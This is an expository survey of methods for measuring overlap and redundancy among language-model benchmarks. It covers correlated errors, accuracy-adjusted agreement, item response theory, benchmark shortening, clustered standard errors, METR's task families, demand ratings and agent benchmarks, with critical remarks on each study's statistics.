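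Several studies have measured how similar models are by comparing their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

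Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to choose them. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more often, with other recorded characteristics held constant. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair.

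You can't always tell from their names how similar two models are. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which made up about a fifth of the test. Kim and colleagues found no public record of a direct relationship between the two models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of agreement between models that adjusts for accuracy, because two accurate models often agree just by being right. If *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, CAPA is (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, independence would have them both right on 64% and choosing the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so *e* is about 0.653. If they agree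 on 80% of the questions, CAPA is about 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, not just its final answers.

Across more than 100 open-weight models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models had a higher average CAPA with similarly capable models from other developers. One possible reason is that the questions strong models still get wrong are unusually hard or misleading for all of them. Kohli tested a version of this explanation with the panel of nine judges, using disagreement among human annotators as the measure of difficulty. On the main dataset, difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and that of independent judges. However, questions that divide people are not necessarily hard for language models.

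Studies of judges also show that, beyond this general similarity, related models make even more similar errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges of product descriptions and found that errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. By Kish's formula, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Adding more models may not help. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that 32 models provided only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on the same type of task as Kohli's nine models.

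Some reported correlations between errors are probably too high. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), every model's error includes the same outcome, which raises the correlation. On questions with even odds, unrelated forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.25 would have errors that correlate at 0.8.

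### Resampling by family

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in a correlation by repeatedly drawing a random sample of models, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result. The usual version draws models one at a time, as if they were independent. A family bootstrap draws whole families of models instead, which usually gives a wider confidence interval around the same estimate.

Sha and Zhao's interval for the correlation between MATH and MuSR in the subset runs from −0.71 to −0.54. This is about as narrow as 188 independent models would give, so it probably doesn't account for related models. If the models provided only as much information as 47 independent ones, the interval would be twice as wide, roughly −0.81 to −0.46. The correlation would still be clearly negative, so relatedness alone is unlikely to explain the reversal.

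Another approach is to keep one model from each family, which can change the estimate itself. Wang took the 148 models in the top half of the extended set and grouped them by the beginnings of their names. This gave 96 families, and Wang kept the best model in each. The participation ratio fell from 4.80 to 4.33, so most of it did not depend on near-duplicates. But grouping by name can miss variants that other developers have renamed.

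Grouping models by developer instead of by family would also keep together different families from one company. Neither grouping accounts for similarities between models from different companies, such as those that Goel and colleagues found. With only a handful of large developers, a bootstrap has too few groups to give a reliable interval. A simple check is to leave out one developer at a time and see whether the result changes much.

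Linguists face the same problem because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates correlations across language families separately from correlations within them. In its example, the type of affixes a language uses, such as prefixes or suffixes, was correlated across families with its use of prepositions or postpositions, but the data were inconclusive within families. A similar analysis of MATH and MuSR could show whether developers that do well on one also do well on the other, even if variants of the same base model gain on one at the expense of the other.

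## How varied are the questions inside one benchmark?

Developers often divide a benchmark into categories and present each one as a separate skill. Sha and Zhao found that the 20 categories in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) form only seven groups. They calculated the rank correlation between every pair of categories across 109 models, then repeatedly merged the most similar ones.

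The largest group contains six categories about choosing and combining several functions, and the next largest contains five about longer conversations. Simple function calls in Python, Java and JavaScript form a third group, with correlations of up to 0.84, and two web-search categories, which correlate at 0.91, form a fourth. The other three groups have one category each, so the published list includes only 19 of the 20 categories. One of these single categories, live irrelevance, tests whether a model refrains from calling a function when no available function fits. It correlates negatively with most other categories, possibly because models that readily call functions do badly on this test but well on the others.

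The count of seven depends on how similar two groups must be before the procedure merges them. MMLU-Pro gives a clearer result. Its 14 subjects correlate at 0.95 on average, so their participation ratio is about 14/(1 + 13 × 0.95²), or 1.1.

### Category averages and single questions

Analysing a benchmark by question can give a very different picture of its variety than analysing it by category. In BFCL, the second principal component captures 26% of the variation between models when the columns are categories, but only 5% when they are questions. Sha and Zhao conclude that category averages make a benchmark look more varied than it is. That can't be a general rule, because their own figure for MMLU-Pro rises from 1.1 by subject to 6.8 by question.

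Averaging questions by subject lowers the participation ratio when it cancels noise. Suppose a benchmark has 14 subjects with 100 questions each, and any two questions correlate at 0.2, whether or not they come from the same subject. The questions share only one underlying ability, and the rest of the variation is random or specific to a single question. Averaging 100 questions removes most of that other variation, so two subject averages correlate at (100 × 0.2)/(1 + 99 × 0.2), or 0.96. If many models are tested, the participation ratio is about 25 when calculated from individual questions and 1.1 when calculated from subject averages.

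Subject averages can also hide differences between questions that cut across subjects. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Position*) ran a factor analysis of 72 models' results on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The four main factors seemed to correspond to types of reasoning, such as multi-step calculation or recall of facts, and questions in the same subject could depend on different factors. If every subject contains a similar mix of these types, the subject averages will agree closely even though the questions require several abilities. The factor labels are tentative because GPT-5 proposed them from the questions most closely related to each factor, and the researchers then revised them.

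Averaging by category raises the count when a small category has unusual results, because each category counts equally. For example, suppose a benchmark has two unrelated categories, one of 950 questions and one of 50, and all the questions in a category give identical results. The participation ratio is 2 by category but only 1.1 by question. Small categories with unusual results may explain the drop in BFCL.

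Questions can produce varied patterns of answers without testing different abilities. Jiang and colleagues also analysed 1,000 deduction puzzles about which animals are afraid of which. The puzzles fell into three clusters, largely according to which answer was correct. Some models apparently tended to choose certain animals, perhaps because it is common sense to be afraid of a wolf. That tendency would inflate an effective number calculated from these puzzles.

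### Item response theory

Psychologists use item response theory to describe how individual questions separate test-takers. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is the question's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when *a* is 1 and 95% when *a* is 3. A program estimates all three sets of values together from the score matrix.

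If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, the question provides *a*²*p*(1 − *p*) units of information about the model's ability. This is highest when the question's difficulty matches the model's ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) illustrates this pattern with questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short descriptions. A question with a discrimination *a* of 2 provides 1 unit of information about a well-matched model but only 0.07 about a model whose ability is two units higher. It would take about 14 such questions to learn as much about the stronger model as from one well-matched question.

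Jiang and colleagues used a simpler version, in which a question's discrimination is the correlation between models' results on it and their total scores on the rest of the benchmark. They compared 567 questions from the original MMLU with 1,000 from MMLU-Pro, and found far fewer questions with low or negative discrimination in MMLU-Pro. A negative value means models with better overall scores tend to do worse on that question, which can happen when the official answer is wrong. But many of the MMLU-Pro questions had become easy for the newer models that took them, so they did little to distinguish those models.

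### How short can a benchmark be?

If many questions provide similar information, a small selection can stand in for the rest. To build *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) started with 28,632 questions from six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU and HellaSwag. They used results from more than 5,000 models to select the most informative questions, and kept fewer than 860, less than 3% of the original set.

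A model's answers to these questions were enough to estimate its score on each full benchmark with a root mean square error (an average that gives extra weight to large misses) of 1.24 percentage points, and its total score with an error of 0.58 points. These errors are small compared with the differences across thousands of models, but large compared with the gaps between close rivals. If the errors for two models are independent, the model with a one-point lead in an estimated benchmark score has the higher full score only about seven times in ten. A single factor underlay the six estimated abilities, and its rank correlation with the total score was 0.94.

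EssenceBench, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, looks for overlap in both wording and model behaviour. It works in three stages:

1. It goes through the questions in order and discards any whose text or pattern of results is too similar to that of an earlier question.
2. It creates random selections of the remaining questions and checks how well each one predicts models' scores on the full benchmark. It then combines the best selections, makes small random changes and repeats the process.
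3. It uses the best selections to estimate how much each question contributes, divides the questions into groups on that basis and searches again within each group.

The table shows prediction errors in percentage points, averaged over the five benchmarks that Wang and colleagues tested.

| Questions kept per benchmark | Random selection | metabench's method | EssenceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
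| 150 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Even 150 randomly chosen questions predict the full score to within about 2 points, so overlap between questions, rather than clever selection, accounts for much of the possible reduction in test length. The advantage over metabench may be smaller than it looks, because Wang and colleagues' version of metabench's method has a larger error at 150 questions than Kipnis and colleagues reported for a selection of similar average size.

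EssenceBench kept every model within 5% of its original rank on HellaSwag using one twenty-fifth of the benchmark's roughly 10,000 questions. On a leaderboard of 1,000 models, 5% is 50 places, so the smaller set is good enough for a rough ranking but not for choosing between models with similar ranks.

Some benchmarks are much harder to shorten than others. Sha and Zhao measured the share of tasks needed to rank 97.5% of model pairs in the same order as the full benchmark. BFCL needed 8% of its tasks, while BigCodeBench needed 56%.

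### What a short version loses

A shortened benchmark can reproduce the full benchmark's average score and still miss rare failures. Suppose a flaw makes a model fail one question in 200. A benchmark of 10,000 questions would contain about 50 failures, enough for a developer to notice a pattern. A random selection of 100 questions would have a 61% chance of containing none. Selecting the most informative questions can make this worse. A question that almost every model answers correctly provides little information about general ability, so this method is likely to drop it, even if it exposes a serious flaw in one model.

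Shortening a benchmark also weakens its coverage of the content. A 100-question version of MMLU-Pro would have about seven questions per subject if it represented all 14 equally. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error in each subject would be about 19 points. A program that selects the questions might not keep all 14 subjects, because models rank so similarly across them that scores in a few can predict the rest. If it dropped law, for example, the short version would miss a model that is unusually weak in that subject.

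Memorised questions are harder to detect in a short version of a benchmark and can distort its scores more. If 5% of the questions in a benchmark of 10,000 have leaked into a model's training data, researchers who know which ones leaked can compare 500 leaked questions with 9,500 others. In a 100-question version, they would have only about five leaked ones. If a model has memorised 30 questions from the short version, its score on that version could rise by as much as 30 points, while its score on the full benchmark would rise by at most 0.3 points.

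EssenceBench's first stage could also discard useful questions, because similar wording alone is enough for it to remove one. One way to detect memorisation is to change a detail in a published question and see whether the model still gets it right. The filter could remove the altered copy as a duplicate, even if models that had memorised the original got the altered version wrong.

A short version also becomes outdated as models improve, because its questions were chosen by how hard they were for earlier models and how well they separated those models, so it needs checking on new ones. It can still improve on the full benchmark for some purposes. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used item response theory to analyse 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks and built smaller benchmarks that matched human preferences between models more closely than the full ones did.

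### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, translate one question into several languages, or generate many questions from one template. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all of its questions wrong, so those questions provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Standard item response theory doesn't account for this, because it assumes that answers to different questions are independent once the model's ability is known.

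The usual standard error of an average also assumes independence. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for grouped questions. The clustered standard error is the square root of the sum of two terms. The first is the square of the ordinary standard error. The second is found by multiplying the two scores' differences from the overall average for every pair of questions in the same group, adding up these products, counting each pair twice, and dividing by *n*².

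If a model gets 70% of 1,000 questions right, with ten questions on each of 100 passages, treating the questions as independent gives a squared standard error of 0.7 × 0.3/1,000, or 0.00021. The standard error is then 1.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.8 points. If results on the same passage correlate at 0.3, each pair of questions on a passage has a covariance of 0.3 × 0.21, or 0.063. Each passage has 90 ordered pairs, so the covariances add up to 567 across the 100 passages. Dividing by 1,000² adds 0.000567 to the squared standard error, which brings it to 0.000777. The standard error rises to 2.8 points, and the interval nearly doubles to about ±5.5 points. By Kish's formula, the 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 270 independent ones.

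Miller compared the two methods using real results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H contain questions about passages of text, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages. The last column shows how many independent questions would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Equivalent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
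| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,900 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but gives a more precise estimate of a model's average score. This is because RACE-H has more passages, with fewer questions on each, and a model's results on questions about the same passage are less alike than in DROP.

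Miller recommends comparing two models by taking the difference between their scores on each question and calculating the clustered error from those differences. If both models do poorly on the same passages, much of that shared difficulty cancels out. In one of Miller's examples, a benchmark needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. A benchmark with grouped questions can need considerably more.

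Repeated answers to the same question also form a group. If a model attempts 100 tasks eight times each, treating the results as 800 independent observations makes the error bar too narrow. Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each question first. *evalci* (2026) provides a software library for clustered and paired comparisons. The paper wrongly attributes Miller's threefold increase in the error bar to repeated answers, but the increase comes from questions that share passages in DROP.

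Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few groups. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from a dozen code repositories, and agents' results can differ a lot between repositories. In one of Sha and Zhao's examples, the second-best agent overall solved 54.5% of the tasks from the astropy repository, while the third-best solved 77.3%. These percentages are consistent with 12 and 17 tasks out of 22, so the gap could be chance. A benchmark built from a single template has only one group, so its results can't show how well a model would do on other templates.

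### How METR handles families of tasks

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, groups similar tasks into families when it estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the method as of March, with about 230 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 tasks each. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

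The March method fits a curve similar to the one in item response theory, with the logarithm of human completion time in place of difficulty and the logarithm of the time horizon in place of ability. The slope varies by model instead of by task. Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly increased as human completion time rose from 2 to 30 minutes.

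METR gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size, to stop large families from dominating the estimate. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally and weighting all families equally. These weights would give the most precise estimate of a simple average if results correlated at about 0.2 within families of 16 and 0.33 within families of four.

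The weights have a modest effect on the estimates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used a simpler method based only on overall success rates, and its estimates were usually within 25% of the original ones. METR thinks the weights account for most of the difference.

METR calculates confidence intervals with a three-stage bootstrap. It randomly draws task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task, and recalculates the weights and the time horizon for each sample. The intervals often extend from half the estimate to twice the estimate, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

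METR draws these samples separately for each model, so the intervals don't account for all the models having attempted the same tasks. Two models' intervals can overlap even if one model is consistently better. To apply Miller's advice on paired comparisons, METR could draw the same families for both models and compare the models within each sample.

METR also uses families to check whether its curve predicts results on unfamiliar tasks. It leaves out one family, fits the curve to the rest and predicts the model's success on the tasks it left out. Leaving out single tasks would make this check too easy, because similar tasks from the same family would remain in the data.

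Families don't capture every similarity between tasks. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had scored highly on tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. METR's suite includes five RE-Bench tasks, and their names suggest that METR treats each as a separate family. If so, METR weights and resamples them as if they were unrelated, even though they all reward skill at optimisation.

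## Can overlap be found by examining the tasks themselves?

Finding overlap from correlations between scores requires results from many models, and the correlations can change depending on which models are included. Researchers have therefore looked for overlap in the tasks themselves by comparing their wording, the abilities they seem to require, or the parts of a model they depend on. These methods differ in how much testing they require.

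| Method | What it compares | What researchers must run first |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | Wording and topic of the questions | A model that represents texts as numbers |
| Demand ratings | Abilities and knowledge each question seems to require | A language model that rates the questions |
| Perplexity signatures | Words whose predictability tracks benchmark scores | Many models, on every benchmark and on ordinary text |
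| Comparison inside a model | Internal weights that affect each benchmark score | One open-weight model, many times |

### Similarity of question texts

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Wu and colleagues used one to compare every pair of benchmarks in their collection. They drew 1,000 random samples from the larger benchmark in each pair, each the same size as the smaller benchmark. They joined the questions in each sample into one text, embedded it and measured its similarity to the text of the smaller benchmark, then averaged the 1,000 results.

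Text similarity stayed in the same low range whether two benchmarks belonged to the same category or to different ones. It therefore barely distinguished a pair of science tests from a pair made up of one science test and one history test.

The procedure may be part of the problem, because the embedding model accepts only a few hundred words and the program cuts off the rest. If a benchmark's questions are long, its embedding reflects only the first few. Comparing questions one by one would avoid this.

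Even a complete comparison of texts would mostly measure topic and phrasing. "What is 48 ÷ 6?" and "Six friends share 48 sweets equally. How many does each get?" require the same division but share few words. Text comparison can also make the opposite error and treat different tasks as duplicates because their wording is similar, as with the altered questions that EssenceBench's wording filter could discard. The Vendi score can combine text similarities into an effective number, but that number will contain the same errors.

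### Signatures from ordinary text

Wu and colleagues developed a second method, based on the idea that a model trained on a lot of chemistry should be good at both predicting words in chemistry texts and answering chemistry questions. A model's perplexity on a word measures how poorly it predicted that word from the preceding text. A benchmark's signature is a set of words on which models' perplexities predict their scores on that benchmark. The experiments used 32 models and 88 benchmarks, although the paper's abstract gives the number of benchmarks as 89.

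1. The researchers took about 17 million words from RedPajama, a public collection of training text, each with up to 30 preceding words. They calculated every model's perplexity on each word.
2. For each benchmark, they measured how closely the perplexities on each word tracked the models' scores. They kept the 1% of words with the strongest positive relationship and the 1% with the strongest negative one.
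3. They built a regression to predict the benchmark score, adding one word at a time until the gain in fit no longer justified the extra complexity. This typically left about 30 words.
4. To compare two benchmarks, they standardised the perplexities within each model and averaged them over each signature. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of averages across the 32 models.

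Benchmarks with the same broad function, such as mathematics or coding, had an average correlation of 0.285, compared with 0.087 for benchmarks with different functions. Mathematics and logic correlated at 0.21, while coding had little in common with most other functions. Logic benchmarks correlated more strongly with instruction-following benchmarks than benchmarks with the same function did with each other. Wu and colleagues suggest that logic benchmarks may in practice often measure instruction following.

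That conclusion depends on signatures that may be unreliable. A regression with 30 predictors and 32 models will fit almost perfectly even if the predictors are meaningless. The search also covered millions of words. Even if none of them had any real connection with a benchmark, the best would still correlate with its scores at more than 0.7 by chance. Predicting the scores of models left out of the search would be a better test.

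The fourth step may also hide real overlap. A signature can contain some words that strong models predict well and others that they predict badly. Averaging across these words partly cancels the pattern they were selected for.

### Why the measures disagree

Text similarities were low, signature correlations were mostly weak, and score correlations were high for almost every pair. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the agreement in scores to how the benchmarks were built. Scores on MMLU's history questions agreed more closely with scores on its chemistry questions than with scores on another history benchmark. Benchmarks with the same answer format also had more similar scores, but their signatures were not significantly more alike.

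The comparison can't isolate the effect of format, because all its multiple-choice benchmarks were MMLU subjects and all six true-or-false benchmarks came from BBH. Benchmarks with the same format therefore also shared a source, and probably instructions and scoring methods. Desai and colleagues' regression is better evidence, because it estimated the effects of format and concept separately.

Differences in the models' overall strength probably explain more of the disagreement. The 32 models ranged from versions of GPT-2, released in 2019, to a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters. Differences that large raise nearly all score correlations. The signature method removes much of this effect by standardising perplexities within each model, but the score correlations still include it. When Navasardyan and Davtyan removed general performance from their robotics benchmarks, the average correlation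 fell by half. A fair comparison with signatures would require a similar adjustment to the scores.

### Ratings of what each task demands

A more direct approach is to rate how much of each ability a question requires. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) built ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a collection of questions rated on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 to "5 or above", using written descriptions and examples of each level.

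In an earlier version of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a puzzle in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and doesn't see someone move it. Working out where she will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Two benchmarks overlap on this measure if their questions have similar ratings. The ratings can differ even when a model scores about the same on both benchmarks. For example, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters scored 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 59.1% on GPQA. According to the ratings, GPQA requires less reasoning but more knowledge of the natural and applied sciences.

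Zhou and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks require the abilities they are meant to test. They called a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its ratings for that ability averaged at least 2 and had a standard deviation of at least 1. They called it specific if its average rating was below 2 for every ability it was not meant to test. None of the 20 benchmarks met both standards, and only five were sensitive to any ability they were meant to test. Three tests of reasoning about time (MenatQA, TempReason and TimeQA) were sensitive only to everyday knowledge.

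These cut-offs are strict and somewhat arbitrary. A benchmark made up entirely of very hard logic problems would count as insensitive to logic because its ratings would barely vary.

Five people rated a sample of questions, and their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86. However, this index can be high when raters give nearly every question the same rating, so it doesn't show how well they distinguish between questions.

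A better test is whether the ratings predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained one program to make this prediction from the ratings and two others to make it from the text. The table shows the chance that a program gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages over 15 models, with more weight on the accurate ones.

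| Questions predicted | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

On entirely new benchmarks, the ratings-based program fell to 0.75 and the other two fell much further. The ratings therefore contain information that applies to unfamiliar tests. On new tasks, though, the ratings-based program did only slightly better than the fine-tuned model. The embeddings came from GloVe, an old method that represents each word the same way in every context, so newer embeddings might do better.

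The scales also overlap with each other. The 2025 version reports that six scales predicted success about as well as the full set. Counting the scales on which two benchmarks differ would therefore exaggerate how different the benchmarks are.

The ratings don't depend on which models take the tests, but they do depend on the list of scales. *ADELE technical blog* describes this as choosing to define abilities in advance instead of extracting them from scores. Tasks that differ only in an ability missing from the list will look identical. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* notes that the first version of ADeLe covers only text, includes no agent tasks and has no questions rated above level 5. A rating also describes what a question appears to require, but a model may answer it another way, such as from memory.

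### Comparison inside a model

If two benchmarks require the same ability, damaging the parts of a model that support this ability should lower both scores. An early method based on a similar idea was Task2Vec, which Alessandro Achille and colleagues introduced in 2019 to compare image-recognition tasks by their effect on a network's weights. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, applied the idea to language models in four steps:

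1. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write ten sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, each designed to test one ability, such as deductive reasoning or recall of facts.
2. They estimated how important each of the model's weights was for each set. To do this, they calculated how fast the model's error changed as the weight changed, multiplied the result by the weight and ignored the sign. This approximates the effect of setting the weight to zero.
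3. For each ability, they made a copy of the model and set the most important 1.024% of the weights in its MLP layers to zero. These layers process each position in a text separately.
4. They ran the original and the damaged copies on ten benchmarks and calculated an impact score for each ability:

(original score − damaged score) / (original score − score from guessing).

An impact of 0 means the damage made no difference, and 1 means it reduced the model to guessing. A negative value means the score improved.

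Kim and colleagues found that benchmarks with similar labels often depended on different abilities. CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open both test knowledge, but CommonsenseQA depended most on inductive reasoning, while NQ-Open depended most on several other abilities, including reasoning about time and space. LogiQA tests logic, but it depended more on common sense and reasoning about time than on deduction. MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, depended on almost every ability, although coding had looked unusually isolated in the signature analysis.

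The method may not distinguish dependence on an ability from general fragility. When the researchers removed the weights for quantitative reasoning from Llama 3.1, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact of 0.04. Its score on NQ-Open, which consists of factual questions, fell from 17.9% to 13.6%, an impact of 0.24. Factual questions are unlikely to need six times as much quantitative reasoning as mathematics problems. More plausibly, even slight general damage removes a large share of a low score. Programming tasks may also be fragile because one mistake can make a whole program fail.

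Removing an equal number of randomly chosen weights would show how much of each decline comes from general damage to the model. The ten question sets are also all multiple-choice, so some of the selected weights may help the model choose between options instead of supporting the ability each set is meant to test.

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The similarity between their profiles averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers conclude that the profiles are broadly consistent because every pair scored above 0.5. But under the paper's formula, unrelated profiles of ten evenly spread random values would have an average similarity above 0.7. The chance level is lower if a few abilities dominate each profile, so 0.64 may reflect some real agreement, but it isn't good evidence of it.

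### The BigCodeBench experiment

Sha and Zhao's BigCodeBench samples suggest that the visible content of tasks has little effect on how differently they separate models. The participation ratio was about 18 for 100 tasks that all use the pandas library and about 19 for 100 tasks spread over seven libraries. The tasks with the most similar results had a ratio of about 10, but it was bound to be lower because Sha and Zhao selected those tasks for the same similarity that the ratio measures.

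Across pairs of tasks, the overlap in libraries had a correlation of only 0.06 with how similarly the two tasks separated models. Tasks that used exactly the same combination of libraries had about the same participation ratio as a random sample.

Visible features, including difficulty and solution length, explained about 11% of the variation in the correlations between tasks. Sha and Zhao attribute the rest to the tasks' logical structure, such as their algorithms and the order in which a program carries out its steps. But they did not measure logical structure, and they leave finding a way to do so for future work. Their appendix defines "structural heterogeneity" as the diversity of the tasks' pass/fail results, so it can't explain why those results are diverse.

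Chance probably explains a substantial part of the remainder. With 153 models, the correlation between two unrelated tasks has a standard deviation of about 0.08, or a variance of 0.0066. Sha and Zhao report that the correlations had an average size of 0.13 and that 93% were smaller than 0.3. If the correlations roughly follow a bell curve, their total variance is about 0.02, so chance could explain about a third of it. Visible features would then explain about 16% of the variation that is not due to chance, and more than half of the total would remain unexplained.

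Logical structure could plausibly affect how strongly tasks correlate, as could unclear instructions, unusually strict checks on the answers and differences in the models' training data. The pass/fail format also limits how strongly two tasks can correlate, and this limit depends on both pass rates, not just the difference between them.

Libraries may still have a small effect. One minor component separated web-scraping tasks from data-analysis tasks, which use different libraries, but it didn't recur reliably when Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves.

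A direct test would use pairs of tasks written for the purpose. Some pairs would need the same algorithm but different libraries, and others the same library but different algorithms. If Sha and Zhao are right, models' results should agree more closely within the pairs that share an algorithm.

### What scores cannot show

Developers can use text similarity and demand ratings to find likely overlap before running the models under test. They could then remove near-copies from their draft questions or replace some of the questions that make the same demands. Zhou and colleagues did something similar with ADeLe-Light, a smaller set that leaves out most questions with redundant ratings. It gave nearly the same ability profiles for their 15 models as the full collection.

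Ratings can also show what a suite leaves out. Most of the benchmarks in ADeLe had few or no questions that required spatial reasoning or an understanding of other people's minds. A score matrix can't show such a gap because it contains results only for abilities that someone has tested.

Scores also cannot show how two tasks are related if every model fails both, because there is no variation to correlate. One task might require advanced chemistry and the other a long logical proof. Demand ratings can describe that difference before any model can solve either task.

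The same applies to abilities that currently improve together. Models rank in nearly the same order on MMLU-Pro's law and physics questions, but ADeLe rates the two kinds of knowledge on separate scales, which would give a developer a reason to keep both sets of questions.

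## How many different abilities do agent benchmarks test?

An agent benchmark gives a model a task in an environment, such as a computer with a faulty program on it, and scores the result of its work, whereas a question-answering benchmark scores its reply to a question. The model takes many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, and sees the outcome of each action before choosing the next. The software that runs this loop, called a harness, provides the model with a list of its tools, carries out its actions and keeps a record of earlier steps.

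These additions create new ways for models to differ. A model may know how to fix a bug but run out of time, misread an error message or have no tool for viewing an image. Agent benchmarks could therefore test more abilities than sets of questions do. But they could also overlap more if most tasks depend on the same skill of keeping a long piece of work on track.

Tests of agents overlapped heavily even before language models took them. The Arcade Learning Environment is a set of 57 Atari video games for comparing learning algorithms. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) used results from 62 algorithms to find a few games that could stand in for the full set. Scores on five games predicted an algorithm's median score across all 57 with a typical error of about 10%, and scores on ten games accounted for 80% of the variation in the logarithm of scores on all the games. Some games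 predicted almost nothing, probably because nearly every algorithm reached the maximum score or did no better than random play.

### One large component and a smaller one

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reports a similar analysis of language-model agents on 54 benchmarks with 6,627 tasks. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranging from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model ran with Terminus-2, a harness that works with models from any company, and with its developer's own harness (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). Each of the 16 model-harness configurations attempted every task three times, at a total cost of more than $300,000.

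Some of the 54 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, were originally sets of questions. The researchers adapted them so that a model could use tools and write its answer to a file. The rest include tests of software engineering, web research, finance and medicine.

| Configurations | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 8 models with Terminus-2 only | 73.7% | 8.2% |
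| 8 models with both harnesses | 67.1% | 10.1% |

These shares imply a participation ratio of about 1.8 with one harness and 2.1 with both. The first component reflects general performance.

The second component separated all eight Terminus-2 configurations from the other eight when both types of harness were included. This means that the choice of harness matters more on some benchmarks than on others, because a harness that raised every score equally would mostly affect the first component. Terminus-2 gives a model only a command line, while the companies' own harnesses can also offer tools for images and web pages.

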